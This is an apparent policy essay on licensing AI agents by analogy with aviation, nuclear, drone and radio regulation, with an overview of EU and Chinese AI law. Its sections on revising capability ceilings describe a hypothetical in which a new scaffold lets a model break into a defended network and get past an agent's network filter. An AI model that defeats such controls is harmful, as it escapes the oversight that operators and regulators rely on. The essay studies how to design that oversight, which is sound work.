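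Lohn's other point is that copies of a model share its flaws. Suppose an airline has 1,000 pilots, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of misunderstanding a rare warning. About ten would get it wrong. If 1,000 copies of M do the same job, and there is a 1 per cent chance that M has this flaw, the expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no copy has the flaw and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. On the other hand, a regulator could never examine every pilot for months, whereas months spent examining M would cover every copy. For these reasons, Lohn considers software standards the better fit for now.

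Treating M like a pilot would change how a regulator examines it, but M would still need an operator. Air New Zealand needs its own approval even though all its pilots hold licences, because it chooses the routes and maintains the aircraft. Pilots who break the rules can also lose their careers, whereas the threat of losing a licence matters to M's developer and customers rather than to M.

The British Act draws on both comparisons. It compares the vehicle's driving with that of "careful and competent human drivers", and the draft principles use observable behaviour on the road as the test instead of numerical targets. The Act places the legal duties on companies. An AI regulator could likewise judge C's work against that of a careful programmer and hold the business that set C's permissions responsible for the result.

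## General licences, class approvals and registration for large numbers of deployments

If businesses set up 100,000 configurations of AI models in a year and a regulator spent 40 hours reviewing each one, it would need about 2,200 reviewers working 1,800 hours a year. The NRC expected to use about 2,450 full-time staff for all its work in the 2026 financial year. If every configuration needs its own review, the number of reviewers required is probably enough to make the fourth premise fail. Regulators of spent nuclear fuel, drones and radio equipment have found ways to avoid reviewing each user, though they differ greatly in how much they check.

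### Who checks what, and when

| Method | Who checks | What they check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The regulator | One applicant and its planned use | Before use |
| General licence | The user; inspectors may follow | Whether the use meets conditions set by a rule | Before use |
| Class approval | The regulator, or a body it recognises | One design, on behalf of everyone who will use it | Before anyone uses it |
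| Self-declaration | The maker or user, who signs a statement | Whether a product or use meets a published standard | Before sale or use |
| Registration | Usually nobody | Nothing; the regulator records who is using what | Before use or soon after |

A self-declaration is a signed statement that the regulator can use against the signer if it proves false. Registration, which China already requires for some AI applications, lets a regulator know whom to warn and inspect, but does not make anything safer by itself. Most regimes combine several of these methods.

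### Spent-fuel casks

US reactor owners can store used fuel in dry casks, sealed containers that stand on a concrete pad at the plant. The NRC reviews each cask design and issues a certificate with conditions, which is a class approval. A federal rule, eCFR's *General license issued*, then gives a general licence to store fuel on site to everyone authorised to possess or operate a power reactor. Owners do not apply for this licence, and the NRC issues no document. The NRC created this arrangement in 1990, after Congress asked for storage methods that needed as few site-specific approvals as practicable.

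The owner has to do the checking instead. Under eCFR's *Conditions of general license issued under § 72.210*, it must:

1. Compare its site with the cask's safety analysis, and establish whether conditions there, such as earthquakes and debris thrown by tornadoes, are "enveloped by the cask design bases".
2. Show in writing that the loaded cask will meet its certificate, that the pad can support it in an earthquake, and that radiation from the site will stay within the limits.
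3. Check whether storing the fuel requires a change to the reactor's own licence, emergency plan or training.
4. Notify the NRC at least 90 days before it first stores fuel.
5. Register each cask within 30 days of loading it, with its certificate and identification numbers.
6. Keep the records, and let the NRC inspect them and the casks.

The general licence for casks is the nearest precedent for a two-stage AI rule with many users. The regulator states the certified limits once, and each operator documents that its own case falls within them. The general licence for a cask ends when the cask's certificate expires, and the owner must then take the cask out of service. The certificate holder must give every user its procedures and tests, according to FindLaw's *Conditions of approval*, so users do not have to work out for themselves how to handle the design.

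By the NRC's count, 68 of its 85 licences for spent-fuel storage sites are general and 17 are site-specific. A general licence shifts most of the work from the regulator to the owner. NRC's *General License Considerations for Spent Fuel Storage* puts the owner's effort at about 200 staff-months, spread over up to three years.

To detect abuse, the NRC has separate inspection procedures for the trial runs before loading, the storage operation and the owner's written evaluations. It knows where every cask is, and a cask is hard to move or hide. The NRC also knows the owners, because each one holds a reactor licence, and the scheme relies on that experience. Most businesses that would run configuration B, the supervised coding agent, have never been through a comparable examination. The cask scheme therefore shows that the legal form works for 68 vetted licensees, but this is weak evidence that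 it would work for 100,000 mostly unvetted businesses.

Class approvals can also become a bottleneck. The NRC's *List of Approved Spent Fuel Storage Casks* shows that one cask certificate, No. 1004, had reached a proposed nineteenth renewed amendment by 2026. Each approval has required a change to the regulations. Power Magazine reports that the agency now proposes to drop that step and keep the safety review, citing "almost 25 years of data indicating that these rules are uncontroversial". A regulator that approved AI models and scaffolds by class should probably do so without changing the regulations each time, from the start.

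### Drones in Europe

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk into three categories:

- **Open.** The drone weighs less than 25 kilograms and stays within the pilot's sight, below 120 metres and away from crowds. The operator may have to register but needs no permission to fly.
- **Specific.** The flight goes beyond those limits. The operator normally assesses the risks and applies to its national aviation authority for an authorisation.
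- **Certified.** The flight carries passengers, for example. As in ordinary aviation, authorities certify the aircraft and the operator and license the pilot.

The specific category has two shortcuts. The first is the standard scenario, a type of flight whose precautions the regulation already lists in detail. One scenario covers flights within sight over ground the operator has closed to outsiders. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, an operator that can keep to the scenario and has a suitable drone only has to submit a declaration and wait for the authority to confirm it.

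The second shortcut is the light unmanned aircraft system (UAS) operator certificate. The national authority examines the company instead of the flight and grants one or more of three privileges listed by EASA: flying standard scenarios without a declaration, approving its own flights where regulators have already worked out the risk assessment, and approving all its own flights. An AI regulator could considerably reduce its workload in the same way, by examining a company once and letting it approve its own new configurations. This would carry the same danger as the FAA's delegation of reviews to Boeing.

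To catch violations, authorities can use the identification signal that many drones must broadcast in flight. EASA's *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions* also requires operators to regularly evaluate and update their precautions, though this helps only with operators who are trying to comply.

### Drones in the United States

Under Part 107 of the FAA's rules, a person who has passed a knowledge test may fly a registered drone under 55 pounds commercially, normally within sight. Neither the drone nor the company needs a certificate. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) counted 453,635 commercial registrations and 481,760 certificated remote pilots in November 2025. Reviewing each of those drones for 40 hours would have taken about 10,000 reviewer-years. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) lists only seven drone operators with a Part 135 certificate, the individual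 approval for carrying other people's goods for pay on longer flights.

Software handles many of the remaining permissions. The FAA publishes a grid of maximum altitudes for the airspace near airports, and an automated system can approve flights up to those altitudes. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* describes an FAA-funded study whose data included 688,716 of these authorisations from January to November 2025.

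The same study shows how hard it is to know whether drone pilots keep to the limits. The researchers used Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position. Of the operations they compared with the grid, 58 per cent were above its altitude limits. Some of those pilots may have had separate approval to fly higher, and ASSURE, the research centre behind the study, warns of problems with data quality. Still, the FAA could not have learned how high these drones flew from its register, and Remote ID cannot detect a drone that doesn't broadcast.

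Companies have needed waivers, which the FAA considers case by case, to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. The proposed Part 108 would replace many of these waivers with two kinds of approval. A company with a small fleet could quickly get a permit, which the law firm Pillsbury (2025) says would cover up to 100 drones for package delivery and 25 for farming, surveying or public-interest work. A company with more drones, heavier ones or flights over more densely populated areas would need an operating certificate, which would require a thorough review. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards and set the limits within which operators must fly them.

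The proposal would make operators keep a record of every flight. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, they would also have to report losses of control, security breaches and any operation that caused more than $500 in property damage. None of these requirements is in force. On 3 December 2026, four days before the FAA's legal deadline to issue the final rule, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that it had been under White House review since 10 July.

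### Radio equipment

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates Wi-Fi routers as equipment and does not require their owners to hold a licence. A laboratory tests a sample, and for most transmitters a private body that the FCC recognises reviews the results and certifies the model. For many devices that emit radio noise only as a by-product, such as computer accessories, the manufacturer may declare compliance itself. Every identical unit can then go on sale. Broadcasters and mobile networks need licences because their transmitters are far more powerful.

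Nobody registers routers, so there is no official count of users. The FCC learns of abuse mainly from complaints about interference and from tests of products already on sale. It can order an owner to switch off a device that interferes with others. According to Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones* (2026), rules that took effect on 13 October 2026 require online marketplaces to display a device's FCC identification number where customers buy it, and they tighten the procedures for modifying authorised devices.

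A marketplace for AI agents could likewise show the certificate number of the model and the approval number of the scaffold. Inspectors could then find unapproved products without visiting customers. This would work best for products whose customers cannot add tools, because the scheme depends on every unit in use matching the one the laboratory tested.

### Three bands for AI

An AI regulator could combine these methods as follows.

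| Band | What it covers | Who checks before use | What the operator files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Approved products that cannot act outside the conversation | The regulator, once for each product | Nothing |
| General licence | Agents whose consequential actions a person approves, in work where a missed error does limited harm | The operator, against the model's certificate and published conditions | A signed evaluation and a registration |
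| Individual licence | Agents that act without approval, or work where one missed error could be serious | The regulator | A full application |

Configuration A, the chat assistant, belongs in the open band. Its vendor would present evidence on hidden tools and monitoring once, to get a class approval. Ten thousand businesses could then use the assistant without filing anything, much as they use routers.

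**Configuration B** would normally qualify for a general licence. Before starting, the business would register and sign an evaluation recording that it is using the certified copy of M and an approved scaffold, and that its approval step and reviewers have passed their tests. If the repository contained software for medical equipment, B would need an individual licence.

Configuration C, the unattended agent, needs an individual licence even in the narrower version without open network access. An operator that had run C well for two years might earn something like the European operator certificate and then approve C for more of its own repositories without applying again.

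The savings depend mostly on how many configurations end up in the top band. Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 are in the open band, 19,000 have general licences and 1,000 need individual ones. The regulator's work might then consist of:

- 200 approved products at 400 hours each, or 80,000 hours
- inspections of 5 per cent of general licensees at 40 hours each, or 38,000 hours
- 1,000 individual reviews at 200 hours each, or 200,000 hours.

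That is 318,000 hours, or about 177 reviewers instead of 2,200. But if 10,000 configurations needed individual licences and only 10,000 had general ones, the regulator would need nearly 1,170 reviewers. Moving from B to C saves businesses the reviewers' wages, so the top band could grow quickly. The fourth premise's claim about numbers is therefore plausible while most agents have human supervision, but doubtful if most do not.

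### Many small deployments, one large harm

Sorting configurations by their individual risk can miss a danger they share. Suppose 10,000 companies run B under general licences, and M tends to choose a particular free software package. A criminal alters the package so that it copies passwords. The update looks routine, so most reviewers approve it. The criminal can then get into thousands of companies at once, even though the security problem at each one is modest.

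Part 108 takes fleet size into account by limiting a delivery permit to 100 drones, but it counts only one operator's drones. Here each operator has a single agent, so the regulator would also have to count agents by model and scaffold. For example, once 1,000 registered agents used the same scaffold, its vendor might need an individual licence and the ability to block a software package for all of them.

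The regulator would also need reports of small incidents. With a reporting threshold as low as Part 108's $500, it could count incidents by model, much as the FAA combines engine shutdowns across the world fleet. It could then use the register to find which businesses to warn. It would have no such list for the open band, where only vendors know who their customers are.

### False declarations

A business could remove the approval step and still declare that it runs B. If inspectors visit a random 5 per cent of general licensees each year, the chance that they visit this one within three years is only about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³). The business might save $60,000 a year by not paying reviewers. If it cared only about money, a fine would have to exceed $1.2 million to deter it ($60,000 / 0.05), even if inspectors always spotted the missing step. A fine that large would be harsh for a small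 company whose administrator had changed a setting by mistake.

Automatic checks would be fairer and would catch more. The scaffold could be built to start only if its current settings match the registration. If M's developer hosts the model, the developer could look for agents registered as B that never pause for approval, and report them. Neither check works reliably when a company runs public weights with its own scaffold. Such a company is in the same position as a drone pilot who has switched off Remote ID. The regulator would depend on inspections, complaints and staff who report their employer to oversee these companies, and might reasonably refuse them a general licence.

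### Splitting a deployment to stay in a lower band

Some US charter companies sell individual seats on flights that passengers can hardly distinguish from a scheduled service, but they operate under Part 135, which is less demanding than Part 121 on matters such as pilot training and maintenance. ch-aviation's *FAA to regulate Part 135 charters open to new authority* calls this a loophole and reports that the FAA's plans to change the rules drew nearly 60,000 comments. The charter airline JSX replied that its safety record was excellent and that stricter rules could reduce service to small communities, according to Flying's *FAA Moves to Restrict Public Charter Flights*. The FAA also considered a new permit for scheduled flights with 10 to 30 seats. An intermediate category like this may be better than putting every borderline case in the strictest one.

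Splitting is easier with agents. A company could divide C in two, so that one agent writes code and a second approves it, and register each as a supervised agent. To prevent this, the general licence should require approval by a human. The company might also divide a large purchasing agent into fifty small ones, each with a spending limit low enough for the general licence. The regulator could respond by treating agents as a single configuration, with one combined limit, if the same company controls them and they work on the same task or share accounts.

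That rule would not cover fifty agents belonging to fifty separate companies. The regulator could extend it to any agents that exchange work, but then a retailer's agent and its supplier's agent would count as one configuration, along with everything the supplier's agent called. A more workable rule would count agents from different companies together only if the companies share owners or have agreed to divide the task. Inspectors would then have to find evidence of an agreement that the companies had a strong incentive not to write down.

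## Revising a certified ceiling when more capability is found

Suppose a regulator has certified that a model cannot break into well-defended networks, and eight months later someone writes a scaffold that lets the unchanged model do so. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, so a regulator should expect such discoveries and decide in advance how to respond. Aviation and nuclear regulators also reopen approvals of unchanged machines when new evidence reveals a danger they had missed.

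### Airworthiness directives

The FAA corrects faults in approved designs through airworthiness directives. Under eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the agency issues one when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or other product and the condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive applies to every product it identifies, including modified ones.

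A directive can require inspections, repairs or new operating limits. An airline that does not comply breaks the law again each time it flies the aircraft. The duty falls on the operator, so the airline pays unless the manufacturer agrees to. Anyone may propose another fix or ask for more time, and the FAA can agree if the result is acceptably safe. Airlines can often get permission to fly an affected aircraft elsewhere for repair.

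Directives go through public rulemaking, according to the Government Publishing Office. The public usually has time to comment, but the FAA can skip this step if the danger is urgent. After the first 737 MAX crash, it issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals.

### The cost test for changing a reactor

The NRC has less freedom than the FAA to change what it has approved. A backfit is a change to a plant, its design or its procedures that results from a new NRC rule or a new interpretation of an old one. eCFR's *Backfitting* requires the agency to show, in a documented analysis, that a backfit would substantially increase protection of the public and that the increase justifies the cost, including the cost of plant downtime.

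The NRC can skip this test if a plant does not comply with its licence or existing rules, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the basic level of safety that every plant must provide. The agency must order changes needed for adequate protection whatever they cost, although it may consider cost when choosing between adequate methods. In urgent cases, it can act first and document its reasons afterwards. The owner pays for the work and can normally choose how to comply.

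### The orders after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactors lost cooling. The accident did not change reactors in the United States, but it showed that one event could disable several reactors at the same site. The emergency requirements that the NRC introduced after the September 2001 attacks had assumed damage to part of a single reactor.

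A year later, the NRC's *Issuance of Order to Modify Licenses* (2012) required every US plant to be able to keep its fuel cool if all its reactors lost power and normal cooling at the same time. A plant would rely first on installed equipment, then on portable equipment kept on site, and finally on supplies from elsewhere. The NRC thought a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and saw no imminent danger. But it found the measures necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to apply the cost test.

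The order took effect immediately, but the work could take much longer:

- Within 20 days, owners had to tell the NRC if they could not comply, and they could ask for a hearing.
- By 28 February 2013, owners of operating plants had to submit a plan.
- They had to finish within two refuelling cycles of submitting it, or by the end of 2016 if that came first.

Owners therefore had just under five years at most to comply. The order also changed the licences of Vogtle 3 and 4, which the NRC had issued a month earlier.

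The cost test proved fairly flexible. NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (2012) required better water-level instruments for pools of used fuel, although the agency lacked enough information for a full cost analysis. It exempted the order from the backfit rule and from the finality rules that protect certified designs, calling this a highly exceptional step. In 2013 it ordered some plants to install stronger vents. NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* shows that the measurable costs exceeded the measurable benefits by $45 million to $100 million, depending on the reactor type and calculation method. The agency justified the vents by citing benefits it had not quantified, such as an extra layer of protection.

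The backfit rule still restrained the NRC. In 2019 the agency turned the first two orders into a general regulation, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events*. It had planned to include new requirements for estimating radiation doses. According to its *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment*, a commenter objected that the agency had not shown these were necessary for adequate protection, and the final rule left them out.

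### How often an AI ceiling would change

An AI regulator would probably have to revise its findings much more often than the NRC does, because people keep finding better ways to use existing models. In an early study of these gains, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques such as tools, prompting and scaffolds, and estimated how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to increasing that computing power more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. If M cost $100 million to train, someone could therefore fine-tune it for less than $1 million.

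More recent measurements also show large gains. In 2026 Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared results for 18 models on a public leaderboard that tests agents with different scaffolds. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. A gain like that could let an attacker do much more within the token limit in M's certificate. But the same scaffold helped some models and hindered others, so a regulator could not judge a new scaffold's effect on M from another model's results. Gundlach and colleagues call their analysis a first pass and warn that scaffolds built for one test may not work as well elsewhere.

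Some well-known scaffolds add little to a model's measured capability. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial coding scaffolds with the general-purpose ones METR normally uses. In repeated resampling of the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7 per cent of samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. The commercial scaffolds mostly serve people who check on the agent as it works, which may partly explain why they did not improve the results. A ceiling tested with a good general scaffold could therefore remain valid after many new products are released.

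A measured ceiling can also change when nobody has learned anything new about the model. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its test results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation penalised high values of β, which made the curves slightly too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting this mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. If a rule had allowed unattended use only for models with horizons under 13 hours, a model measured at 15 hours on 2 March could have failed, then passed the next day when its horizon was recalculated as 12 hours.

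Other reasonable choices can change the estimate more. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on all of METR's tasks, but only 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the publicly available ones. When METR instead counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the model's record became strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

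METR thinks the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January. A regulator using such a measure should fix the test version in each certificate and ignore small changes in the estimate. It should respond differently if M does something that the certificate treats as impossible.

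### A procedure for revising M's certificate

An AI regulator could combine the broad reach of an airworthiness directive with the NRC's distinction between essential changes and those that must justify their cost. For a serious discovery, the procedure might work as follows, with illustrative time limits:

1. Developers, operators and scaffold vendors must tell the regulator within 72 hours if they find that M can exceed its ceiling. Anyone else may report it confidentially.
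2. The regulator's testers try to reproduce the result. They read the logs to make sure that M did not find a leaked answer or exploit a fault in the test. One result they can reproduce is enough for temporary action, but a permanent change requires a second laboratory to confirm it.
3. The regulator sets a provisional ceiling by withdrawing the finding that has proved wrong. The rest of M's certificate stays in force.
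4. Licences that depend on that finding tighten automatically. Each licence already lists the findings it relies on and a safer configuration to use if one of them lapses.
5. Operators get hours to comply if an agent could use the new ability without a person's approval, and weeks if a person would have to approve its actions.
6. Developers and operators have 20 days to appeal. The restriction normally applies in the meantime, but they can ask for its suspension on the ground in the NRC's orders, that it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". It lapses after 90 days unless the regulator confirms it.

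The fourth step is essential if there are many licences. If 20,000 licences depended on M and each took an hour to amend, one revision would occupy 11 reviewers for a year. The fourth premise, that review can keep up with configurations, would then fail even if the regulator had managed to issue all the licences.

Suppose a security researcher writes a scaffold that plans attacks in a new way but uses only the kinds of tools that the regulator's testers had tried. With it, M breaks into a well-defended test network using eight million tokens, within its certificate's limit of ten million. The regulator's testers repeat the attack 40 times and succeed nine times, a success rate of 22.5 per cent. Even with so few trials, the true rate is very probably above 10 per cent. The regulator therefore withdraws the original finding, which relied on 300 failures against easier networks that had suggested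 a rate below 1 per cent.

| Configuration | First day | During the review |
|---|---|---|
| A, the chat assistant | Businesses that use it do nothing | The vendor checks accounts for hacking requests within two weeks |
| B, the supervised coding agent | The operator confirms that the agent still has no network access | The operator tests its reviewers again within 30 days |
| C, the unattended coding agent | The agent stops within an hour, then may run as B | It stays supervised until testers have attacked its network filter using the new scaffold |

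C has to stop because its licence relied on M being unable to get past a well-built filter. If C cannot stop safely at once, the operator could supervise it until it can, much as the FAA lets an airline fly a faulty aircraft to a repair shop. Running as B during a two-month review would cost the operator about $10,000, at $60,000 a year for reviewers.

The greatest danger may come from someone who uses none of these configurations, because anyone with access to M through its developer's online service could run the new scaffold. The developer would therefore also have to block hacking requests from unvetted accounts on the first day. If M's weights are public, the regulator can still restrict C but cannot stop other people from using the new scaffold.

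The developer should pay for retesting M because all its customers rely on the result. Each operator would pay for its own checks and extra reviewers, as airlines and reactor owners do, unless its contract made the developer responsible.

### Stable approvals and the incentive to look away

Investors have good reason to want lasting approvals, as the nuclear industry argued in 1989, and the US government still takes this concern seriously. In July 2026, in response to Executive Order 14300, the NRC proposed new thresholds for design changes that it initiates itself. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the proposal would also remove increased standardisation as a reason for changing a certified design.

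This argument is weaker for AI agents. A large reactor costs billions of dollars and should run for decades, while C costs little to set up and can go back to being B in an afternoon. But a bank that has dismissed its reviewers cannot replace them quickly, and few businesses would build an important service around C if they might lose it without warning. A fallback written into the licence would let businesses plan for that loss. For less serious discoveries, the regulator could apply a cost test and make changes only twice a year. It should say in advance which discoveries are dangerous enough to need immediate action, since the Fukushima orders show how far an agency may stretch a cost test when it is worried.

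Quick revision also gives M's developer a reason not to look for hidden abilities. Suppose M has one that would cost the developer $20 million in lost sales if the regulator learned of it. A thorough search would find it, but if the developer does not search, there is a 30 per cent chance that an outsider will find it. A developer that cared only about money would search only if the fine for missing the ability were more than about $47 million, because at that level the expected loss from not searching is 0.3 × ($20 million + $47 million), or about $20 million. If the regulator paid outsiders to search and raised their chance of success to 80 per cent, a fine of just over $5 million would be enough. Paying outsiders would also encourage them to build tools for attacks, so they should be paid only if they keep their methods confidential.

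A duty to report new capabilities does not help if the developer never tests for them. The regulator could make M's certificate lapse unless independent testers search again every three months, at the developer's expense. To measure a model's maximum ability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend testing it with several scaffolds and taking the best result. The testers could do this with the strongest scaffolds released since their last search. A developer that found a problem itself and reported it promptly should pay no fine, because a fine would make it safer for its staff not to run the test.

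## What AI law already asks of models and of systems

Several AI laws already treat a model separately from the products built on it. The European Union has one set of duties for models and another for certain systems, and China reviews models and then registers the applications that call them. But none of these laws certifies an upper limit on what a model can do, and they require very little of a business that runs an agent unattended.

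### The EU's duties on models

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the EU's AI Act with the amendments of July 2026. The Act's first tier covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. Under Articles 53 and 54, a company that puts such a model on the EU market must:

- keep documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
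- give separate documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

Companies that publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model poses "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and may consider the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

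Article 55 also requires the developers of these models to test them, including with deliberate attacks, and to assess and reduce any risks to the EU as a whole. They must protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. Model M would very probably be over the threshold. But the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to ability, and a scaffold that doubled M's success rate would leave that amount unchanged.

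The developer does not need anyone's approval to release M. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US and international rules, points out that the Act does not require an outside evaluation either. The developer tests its own model and keeps the results ready for the AI Office.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. These orders resemble the FAA's airworthiness directives, except that the FAA has already examined the aircraft when it issues one.

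### High-risk systems and their users

The Act's second tier covers "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their purpose. Some are safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Others have uses listed in the Act, such as choosing job applicants, deciding who gets credit or running critical infrastructure.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Article 16 requires the provider to manage risks, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and run a quality management system. Under Article 43 it must then show that the system complies. For most listed uses, the provider assesses this itself. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed an outside check. Article 49 requires the provider to register most systems with a listed use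 in a database before selling them.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the business that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system seems dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. The provider's instructions bind the deployer much as a flight manual binds an aircraft's operator, but no regulator has approved them.

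Most deployers in the EU need no licence and do not register, although public authorities must register their use of many high-risk systems. Unlike an airline, a business using high-risk AI will usually have contact with its regulator only if something goes wrong.

### What M's developer has to pass on

The main link between the two tiers is the documentation that M's developer must give companies building on M. It must explain M's abilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own duties, and include M's intended tasks, the technical requirements for using it and the developer's acceptable-use policy. The developer must also keep the documentation up to date, so a software firm that had built a coding agent on M should learn if a new version made much larger changes to code. The developer does not have this duty to the firm's customers, whose reviewers would have to check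 the larger changes.

The amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) strengthened two related duties for high-risk systems. First, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will give. Second, if another company turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, that company becomes the provider, and the original provider must tell the new one about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give it access for testing. Breaching either duty can lead to a fine.

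The second rule has a large exception. The original provider owes no such help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Many vendors will probably put this restriction in their terms, which would leave the company that most needs the information without a right to it.

All of this is information, but the fifth premise requires limits. The acceptable-use policy may forbid some uses of M, but M's developer writes it, can change it and enforces it by contract. The Commission does not approve the policy, and no authority has to refuse a system that breaks it. Incident reports go to the AI Office, but the Act does not require the developer to send them to everyone building on M. A warning like the one from Davis-Besse could therefore fail to reach the next operator.

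### New dates and a new supervisor

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). It postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
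| Commission's enforcement powers over models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties on models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems with a listed use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every later copy of the same "type and model", so a vendor could start selling a hiring agent in November 2027, before the rules apply, and keep selling identical copies for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A type certificate also covers every copy of a design, but it is issued only after a regulator has examined the design, and the exemption requires no such examination.

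The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising systems built by the developer of the underlying model or by a sister company. National authorities still supervise such systems in certain sensitive areas, including regulated products and critical infrastructure. They also supervise the customers who use these systems. If M's developer sells its own coding agent to an accounting firm, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the firm.

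The AI Office can inspect the developer's premises, order access to the system and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. One authority can therefore examine both M and the agent, which should make it easier to notice when an assumption about one no longer fits the other. The Office may hear of problems late, however. A national authority that suspects a fault in such an agent can refer the matter to the Office, which then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

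The AI Office is responsible for approving some of these systems before sale, through outside assessors acting on its behalf. This applies only if the Act already requires an outside assessment. Among the listed uses, that currently means biometric systems. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a list of technologies that assessors can be qualified to examine, but being on that list does not make any agent high-risk.

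### China's filing and registration

China comes closer to two separate approvals. The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*) cover services that produce text, images or other content for the public in China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must have the service assessed for safety and file it with the authorities.

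A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model can go through registration, a lighter process than filing. The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains the difference.

| | Filing a model | Registering an application |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A company offering a generative model to the public | A company whose public product calls a filed model |
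| Safety assessment report | Required | Not required |
| Other material | Service agreement, privacy policy, list of blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts | Largely the same |
| Result | A filing number | A separate launch number |

"Filing" suggests that a company only has to send in a form, but the process works much more like an approval:

1. The company assesses its own service and sends the documents and test accounts to the provincial cyberspace office.
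2. The provincial office reviews them and runs safety tests. If the service fails, the company has to revise its documents or adjust the model and apply again.
3. The national office repeats the review and issues a number if it is satisfied.

The company must supply one test account with its extra content filters and another without them, so testers can see what the model does when the filters are off.

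Official notices confirm that the authorities keep the two lists separately. By 28 February 2026, companies had filed 796 services and registered 481 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. A notice in May, summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, added 72 services and 49 applications. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) counts more than 200 filed models and 147 registered applications in the capital. The sources differ on who decides about applications. According to Guangzhou's guide, they go to the national office along with the models, but according to a statement released with the February figures, local offices handle them.

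An application also has to display the name and filing number of its model, according to a Beijing notice reported by the financial news service 智通財經 (2025). If the authorities found a serious fault in a filed model, they could use these numbers to find the products that depend on it. No other AI law described here links the tiers so directly.

China's rules still differ greatly from aviation's. The filing material suggests that reviewers look mainly at what a model might say, using blocked keywords and test questions, and much less at whether it could break into a network. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of the national standard for these services, also expresses doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

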